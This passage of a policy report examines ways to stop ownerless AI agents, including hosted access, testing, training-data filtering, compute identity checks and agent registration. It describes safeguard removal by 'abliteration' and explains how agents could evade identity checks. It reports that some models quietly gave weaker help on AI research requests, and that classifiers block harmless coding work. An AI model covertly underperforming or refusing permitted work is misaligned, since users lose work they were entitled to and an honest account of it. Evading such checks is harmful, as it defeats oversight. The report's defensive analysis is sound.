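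Some people argue that competition law is another obstacle, because the US government could use it against companies that agree to slow down together. Any such agreement would also be much weaker if a company stayed out of it. Leicht thinks that if even one major developer defected, the world would face almost as much risk as before.

Even a successful agreement would affect agent launches only indirectly. If the most advanced models improved more slowly, the open-weight models that follow them probably would too, which would give defenders more time. But people could still launch agents with the weights they already have. The letter does not mention open weights, and someone could support it and still publish them. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) lists OpenAI among the 235 companies that signed that summer's letter in favour of open-weight AI.

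The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security comes closer to addressing release. Governments and companies agreed to it on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Its signatories promise to develop a common framework for testing advanced models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They also promise to publish non-sensitive findings, share warnings about serious incidents and give whistleblowers secure ways to report concerns.

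In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as published by Government.nl, developers commit to building mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control", even during training and internal use. This covers an accident like the one at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's models were still running on OpenAI's own computers, but not an agent that a stranger runs on downloaded weights.

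In the other passage, which concerns altered models, developers acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards, including by "abliteration", which means editing a model's weights so that it no longer refuses requests. They say that addressing this danger is important, but that open-weight development has benefits worth preserving. They neither promise to withhold any model nor agree on a level of danger above which they would.

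Published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. The Dutch government's list, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI. The declaration was still open to new signatures, which may explain the additions.

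The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*), although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked means of enforcement. Its effect on open-weight models also depends on whether their publishers signed. Mistral did, but neither government's list includes Moonshot or Amazon, which developed the strongest Chinese and American open-weight models.

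### Why agreement within one country is not enough

Agreement within a country can reduce the number of independent decisions but still leave more than one. Bostrom and colleagues warn that if everyone defers to national law and no international law applies, the unilateralist's curse reappears between nations. The nation with the most favourable view of an initiative is then the most likely to allow it.

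Suppose twenty countries each contain five people able to launch an agent, and the launch would be worth −1. If all hundred people act on their own judgment, a launch is practically certain. If each country instead holds a majority vote among its five, each has only a 3.1% chance of approving the launch, but the chance that at least one of the twenty approves it is 47%. A single majority vote among all hundred would almost never approve it. In this example, national votes roughly halve the risk, and most of the remaining risk exists because the countries decide separately.

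Slowing AI development raises a similar difficulty, and rivalry makes it worse. After the American companies called for a slower pace, China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering". Singer thinks the dismissal reflects current politics more than a permanent position, and that Beijing may reconsider if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Later that month, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A channel lets governments exchange evidence, the first remedy for the curse, but it does not commit either government to restraint.

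Researchers disagree about how long the United States could slow AI development without China doing the same. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the country's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a few months' lead in research, so it might lose little by slowing down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies to Amodei that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because the American lead is much shorter than that, he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. Both could be right, since the American advantage may be large enough for a pause of months but not for one of a decade.

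China also has to want the agreement. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that would keep it permanently in second place. An agreement on pace therefore has to address the two countries' relative power as well as their shared risks.

A norm against launching ownerless agents might be easier to agree on than one against publishing weights. Neither government gains much from an agent that it cannot direct, tax or switch off, while open models win customers and influence for the country that produces them. Even if the two governments agreed to forbid launches, an agent could rent computers in a third country that had made no such promise, and deal with people anywhere, including in the two countries that had.

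## Access rules that change who can act alone

Norms work only on people who are willing to follow them. Access rules can also restrain the unwilling, because a developer, a cloud company or a government enforces them. Suppose that N actors are able to launch an ownerless agent, that each does so with probability r, and that a launch does harm h on average. If the harms of separate launches add up, the expected harm is

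N × r × h.

Keeping a capable model's weights private lowers N. Making the people who launch agents traceable lowers r, and publishing a weaker model or making agents easier to catch lowers h. Halving any of the three halves the expected harm.

### Hosting a model instead of publishing it

Under hosted access, also called structured access, customers can build agents on the developer's model and give them goals and wallets, but the developer can cut off any of these agents. Only the developer, or someone who steals the weights, could launch a self-sovereign agent that has its own copy of the model.

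A host can also block particular requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and stop the ones that look dangerous. The company deliberately sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so someone who finds a small gap in the safeguards usually gets only harmless help. The model also refuses reasonable requests from ordinary programmers as a result.

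Such classifiers would rarely flag an agent that supports itself by writing reports, because none of its requests looks dangerous. To find that agent, a host would have to examine the whole account, including who pays for it and whether a person ever steps in.

Anthropic has also released models in stages. With Claude Mythos Preview, it kept the weights and gave more users access over time, whereas OpenAI staged the 2019 release of GPT-2 by publishing larger and larger versions that it could not take back. Gerstenhaber (2026) announced on 7 April 2026 that selected Google Cloud customers could use Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the first users included eleven partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

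Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to the list. Security teams and life scientists can now apply to use a successor through verification programmes, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes. The company could have shortened the list if misuse had appeared at any stage.

These stages restricted access to hacking and biology skills, but not to the general skills an agent needs to support itself financially. Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. It scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, compared with the 2.5% success rate that Qu and colleagues had cited. Because Anthropic hosts Fable 5.2, customers can't turn it into a self-sovereign agent.

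Hosting reduces customers' privacy. Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse. It plans to offer large customers automated monitoring of records that stay on their own systems, which would avoid most of this loss of privacy.

Access rules can also hinder research. Willison (2026) describes an outcry in June over a passage in the technical documentation for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to which the models would detect requests for help developing advanced language models and give less effective help without telling the user. Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the limits visible, but Willison would have preferred the company to drop them. The restriction also affected competition, since some of the people it hindered were building rival models. Once a researcher has downloaded a model, its developer cannot quietly change that copy.

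### The June 2026 shutdown

A host can withdraw a model quickly, as Anthropic did after the US order of 12 June 2026. It had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), gives the same sequence of events.

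Any agent that relied on either model would have stopped working until its software switched to another model, however many servers the agent had rented. The order did much less to keep hacking skills from attackers. It followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. But every other model Anthropic then tested could produce the same demonstration, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the order did not cover.

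Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests.

Hosting reduces the number of people who can launch an agent by giving a few organisations control over everybody's access. In late June the US government decided which American organisations could use Mythos 5 again, while foreign partners waited. Fortune reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. A hospital in another country has no say in what those interests are. At the administration's request, OpenAI also temporarily limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers approved by the government.

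A court or regulator with published criteria could limit this power while preserving the ability to stop a dangerous agent. Independent hosts in several countries would make customers less dependent on one government, though each additional holder of the weights could leak or decide to publish them.

### Verified downloads

Some researchers need the weights themselves, for instance to study what happens inside a model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of access between hosting a model and publishing it. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded an agreed safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it. Others could experiment in a sandbox, where they can work with the model but cannot copy the weights.

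Medical databases such as the UK Biobank already screen researchers this way. The threshold for access would depend on how safe the model had been shown to be, so a developer could move it to a more open tier as safeguards improved.

With verified downloads, as with agent launches, the risk grows with the number of parties who can act alone. If 200 institutions each hold a copy of the model and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 87%. After a leak, anyone could obtain the model. The sandbox avoids this problem because researchers never hold the file, but it rules out some experiments, and someone has to pay to run it.

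A licence that forbids certain uses is a poor substitute for either. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. Someone who launches an agent anonymously would have even less reason to obey such terms.

Tiers also require developers to agree on the threshold. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks of general ability. Those benchmarks did not measure the danger that worried Anthropic, but they show how one company's caution can fail to limit access to a similar model. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. This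 would probably affect universities and small companies most.

### Compulsory testing before release

In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests of whether AI models pose dangers in hacking and biology, and of their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. The tests would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Amodei says testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate because biological weapons made with AI would threaten it too.

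A test reduces N only if somebody can block the release of a model that fails. In July 2026, American and British officials tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 by having it attack a simulated company network. TechInformed reports that it reached step 17 of the attack on average, compared with 11 for the previous best open-weight model and 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. They could warn the public but had no power to stop Moonshot, a Chinese company, from publishing the model's weights.

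The voluntary American scheme is based on an executive order of June 2026. If a developer agrees to take part, the government can examine its most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to ABC News. The scheme reportedly leaves out the open models for which early tests matter most.

Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a system is safe than failing one is that it is dangerous. Zhang cites the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately funded state weapons programmes.

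None of the dangers on Amodei's list quite matches the one that self-sovereign agents pose, so testers would also need to give a model a small budget and measure whether it could cover its costs for weeks, find new hosts and recover after losing an account. The result would depend on the launcher's resources, since an agent that fails with $20 and an inexperienced launcher might succeed with $1 million and a team of engineers. Zhang recommends that testers specify in advance the people they are worried about, including their technical skill, money, organisation and available time.

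Compulsory tests cost money and delay useful models. Large companies can bear these burdens more easily than small ones, so the exemption for less capable models protects competition as well as research. But the exemption has to be revised as cheaper models improve. If a small laboratory's model became able to support itself as an agent, the laboratory's size would be no reason to exempt the model.

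### Publishing a weaker model

Filtering the training data lets a developer publish weights and still withhold some abilities. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for knowledge related to biological weapons. Their filter first searched each document for suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", and more than 90% contained too few to need a closer look. A small AI model could then classify the rest to determine which to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

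The resulting models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. But no defence in the study withstood an attack that combined retraining with dangerous facts supplied by the user.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made filtering more precise by removing individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents, which did less damage to useful knowledge. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The filter worked better as models grew, and for the largest models it was equivalent to making training on medical text 7,000 times less efficient.

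Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained models to be worse at medicine while they were learning everything else. To restore the knowledge in a model with a billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. But that model is small, and Kimi K3 is about 3,000 times larger.

A developer could also combine filtering with structured access. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add small modules to each layer of a network, one for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, the virology module always learns from it, while the rest of the network learns from it only part of the time. If Eᵢ is what part i contributes to a layer's output, the layer passes on

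Σ mᵢEᵢ,

where mᵢ is 1 if the part is switched on and 0 if it is off. The main part always stays on. Switching off the virology module removes most of the model's special knowledge of viruses without further training.

A single training run can therefore produce one version for the public and others for verified virologists or security teams. In an open release, the developer would have to delete the sensitive modules from the file, because users could switch on any that remained. Amodei calls this research a promising way to make open-weight models safer. The experiments tested models of up to five billion parameters against attackers with about half a million tokens of text, so a well-funded group might recover more of what was deleted.

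### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried filtering on a commercial model in October 2026, before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company had noticed that the model's hacking skill rose steadily during the later stages of training, although nobody had set out to teach it this. Moonshot traced the increase to security material in its general training data and to security exercises among the model's practice tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

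Moonshot then tested two versions of the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. To pass, a version had to make the target run code of the attacker's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
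| Kimi K3.1 Pro without filtering | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as published | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. This is possibly because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so the model had already learned a great deal before the filter was applied, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start.

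Moonshot told reporters that it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). By its own comparison, it met that standard because the best closed models were ahead. But the standard is lenient, because it allows open models to become as dangerous as closed ones already are. An attacker who wanted an open model with more hacking skill could also have used DeepSeek's. The filter therefore probably did little to limit attackers, although it would do more if other developers filtered their models too.

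### Whether a filter could remove autonomy

Nobody in these experiments tried to remove a model's general ability to work by itself, and it is hard to see which texts they would have filtered out. A filter can find documents about pathogens by their vocabulary, but no similar word list identifies the texts that teach a model to plan, notice a mistake and try again, because these skills can be learned from programming guides, novels and repair manuals.

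Abilities also carry over from one subject to another. Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories, leaving out three or four of the 48 topics each time. A model that had seen no stories about deadlines still predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model does 65% of the way through training. Planning and persistence probably carry over even more easily, because nearly every long task uses them.

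Developers also sell this ability. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a project in which the model taught a simulated human body to walk. Over 167 rounds, the model studied failed attempts and changed its approach. The figure collapsed within seconds at first, but by the end it walked for 11.2 seconds. The same persistence would help an agent that kept losing customers or servers. A model without it might still answer questions well but would be of little use for the work people now give agents.

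A developer could try to remove only the knowledge that self-sustaining agents need and most customers don't, such as how to copy a model to a new host or rent servers without identification. But a competent launcher could get around this with some extra work, because an agent connected to the internet can look up a cloud company's instructions, and the launcher can write the necessary steps into the agent software.

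Limiting the range of a model's skills is more promising than limiting its autonomy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes autonomy, generality and intelligence, and gives a robotic lawn mower as an example of a highly autonomous machine that lacks the other two. An AI model that only processes invoices could likewise work unattended without being able to find customers or manage servers. Such a model would suit many businesses, but it would not replace the general models that people download for their wide range of skills. A filter that removed general autonomy from those models would almost certainly remove much of their usefulness too.

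### Checking who rents the computers

An ownerless agent has to keep buying computing power, so the companies that sell computing power could intervene by verifying the legal identity of anyone who opens a large account, as banks do. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball argues that nobody should be able to rent large-scale computing anonymously from a company such as Amazon Web Services, or to order synthetic DNA anonymously.

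Identity checks would discourage some launches because investigators could trace an agent to the person who opened its first account. The checks could also make it harder for a running agent to spread. Suppose an agent's copies start new ones twice as fast as the authorities shut copies down. If checks blocked 60% of the attempts to rent machines for new copies, copies would start 0.8 times as fast as they were shut down, and eventually none would be left.

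That result assumes that a refused agent gives up. If a tenth of providers don't check who their customers are and have spare machines, the agent can go to them, and the checks elsewhere only delay it. It might also use a stolen identity or pay a person to open an account. A launcher who doesn't mind being identified can use their real name.

People can avoid the checks entirely by running small models on home computers. The largest open-weight models need several data-centre chips, so checks would have the most effect on the most capable agents. As smaller models improve, people will be able to run increasingly capable agents without passing the checks.

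Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in June, which suggests that even a leading company may know little about who uses its services. Finding out would cost money and create records that hackers could steal or governments could misuse, for example to identify a dissident who runs a translation service. Checking only customers who rent a lot of computing power would protect most people's privacy and spare small cloud companies from screening every minor account, which could drive them out of business.

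### Registering agents instead of banning them

Ball also wants every agent to have a persistent identifier, comparable to an American's Social Security number. If the agent has an owner, anyone dealing with it could find out that a person is responsible for it. An ownerless agent would have its own identifier and could trade with people and companies as long as it obeyed the law. If it committed crimes, the authorities could blacklist it and freeze its assets.

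Ball opposes a complete ban because he expects it to push agents towards crime. An agent that cannot sell honest work still has to pay for computing, so it may turn to fraud or blackmail. He compares this with the war on drugs, in which prohibition made some harms worse.

Registration would be better than a ban only if it reduced the share of agents that turn to crime by a larger factor than it increased the number of launches. Suppose a ban would cut launches from twenty to ten, and eight of the ten agents would turn to crime. If registration allowed all twenty launches and 30% of the agents turned to crime, there would be six criminal agents, two fewer than under the ban. If 50% turned to crime, there would be ten criminal agents, and the ban would be better. Nobody has the data to estimate these shares.

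The comparison with drugs also has a weakness. Drug users want the product, and sellers will take risks to supply it. But customers of ownerless agents would lose little under a ban, because agents with owners can do most of the same honest work. Whether banned agents turned to crime or ran out of money would depend on how well computing providers enforced the ban.

An identifier is less useful when nobody is responsible for the agent. Freezing its wallet might recover some money for victims, but they would have no owner to sue for the rest. A registry could require a deposit before an ownerless agent starts trading, which would also discourage people from launching agents casually.

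Ball suggests two designs, one that identifies each running agent and one that identifies the model it uses. Under the second, if agents using one model committed enough crimes, all ownerless agents using that model could be blacklisted. Ball thinks this collective punishment might give AI systems that do research a reason to make their successors behave better. But it would also punish lawful agents for the conduct of others, and it could be hard to apply to an open-weight model, because users can retrain it and disguise its origin.

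He would limit what registered agents could do in the physical world, for example by stopping them from buying houses or operating construction machinery. He also wants to preserve anonymous speech by letting people prove to a social-media site that they are human without revealing who they are. Anonymity protects critics of powerful people, but a badly designed system could become a record of everything people and their agents do online.

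No such system exists, and Ball is unsure who could build it. He thinks governments would have to be involved, but he doubts that the US government is competent enough to lead, and Americans distrust federal identification schemes. An agent could refuse to register, so the system would work only if enough banks, shops and computing providers rejected unregistered agents.

### What the EU AI Act covers

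The European Union's AI Act already sets compulsory rules for companies that put general-purpose AI models, including open-weight models, on the EU market. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and require the provider to reduce serious risks. It can also restrict a model's availability or order its withdrawal, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

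Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, but not if their model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code published in July 2025 explains how to comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the code emphasises safeguards and documentation before release because open models are hard to monitor afterwards.

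The Commission has the most power before publication. Afterwards it can fine a developer and order it to remove its own download page, but it cannot delete the copies people have already made. A developer with no business in Europe may also have little reason to pay a fine.

The Act places far fewer duties on a person who downloads a model and launches an agent. That person did not develop the model, so they usually do not count as its provider. The duties for users of AI systems exclude purely personal activities, so a hobbyist may have none. An artist or trader who launches an agent professionally falls under the Act, but its requirements for human oversight concern high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Writing articles or trading cryptocurrency would not normally count as a high-risk use.

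The Act also defines a user as someone with authority over the system, so an ownerless agent has no user once its launcher gives up control. The Act does not specifically forbid launching an agent that nobody can stop. If the agent commits fraud or breaks into a computer, ordinary criminal law may still apply to the launcher, provided that investigators can find the person and show what they intended.

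### When a rule covers almost everyone

A rule that stops everyone it covers can still leave a large risk if it misses a few people. Suppose 1,000 actors could each launch an agent, and each has a 1% chance of doing so. The table shows the risk that remains if a rule stops some of them and has no effect on the others.

| Share of actors the rule stops | Actors remaining | Expected launches | Chance of at least one launch |
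|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 500 | 5 | 99% |
| 90% | 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 95% | 50 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 99% | 10 | 0.1 | 10% |

A rule that stops 95% of the actors still leaves a 39% chance of at least one launch in a period. To bring that chance below 5%, the rule would have to stop 99.5% of them. But stopping 95% reduces the expected number of launches from ten per period to one every two periods, which is a great improvement if each launch does limited harm.

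The people a rule misses may be the ones most eager to launch, because those determined to release an agent have the most reason to move to a country without the rule or use a provider that ignores it. If the remaining 50 actors each had a 5% chance of launching, the chance of at least one launch would be 92%.

In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to create malicious software and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws, according to AsiaOne. The American order in June restricted foreigners' access to two hosted models. Neither measure addressed someone who launches an honest-looking agent using model weights that are already public.

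Several incomplete measures can together greatly reduce expected harm. If withholding weights cut the number of actors able to launch an agent from 1,000 to 100, identity checks halved each actor's chance of launching from 1% to 0.5%, and faster shutdowns halved the harm from each launch, expected harm would fall by 97.5%. The chance of at least one launch would still be 39% if the actors decided independently. The combination would be well worth having if a typical agent did modest damage, but much less reassuring if a single agent could do irreversible harm.
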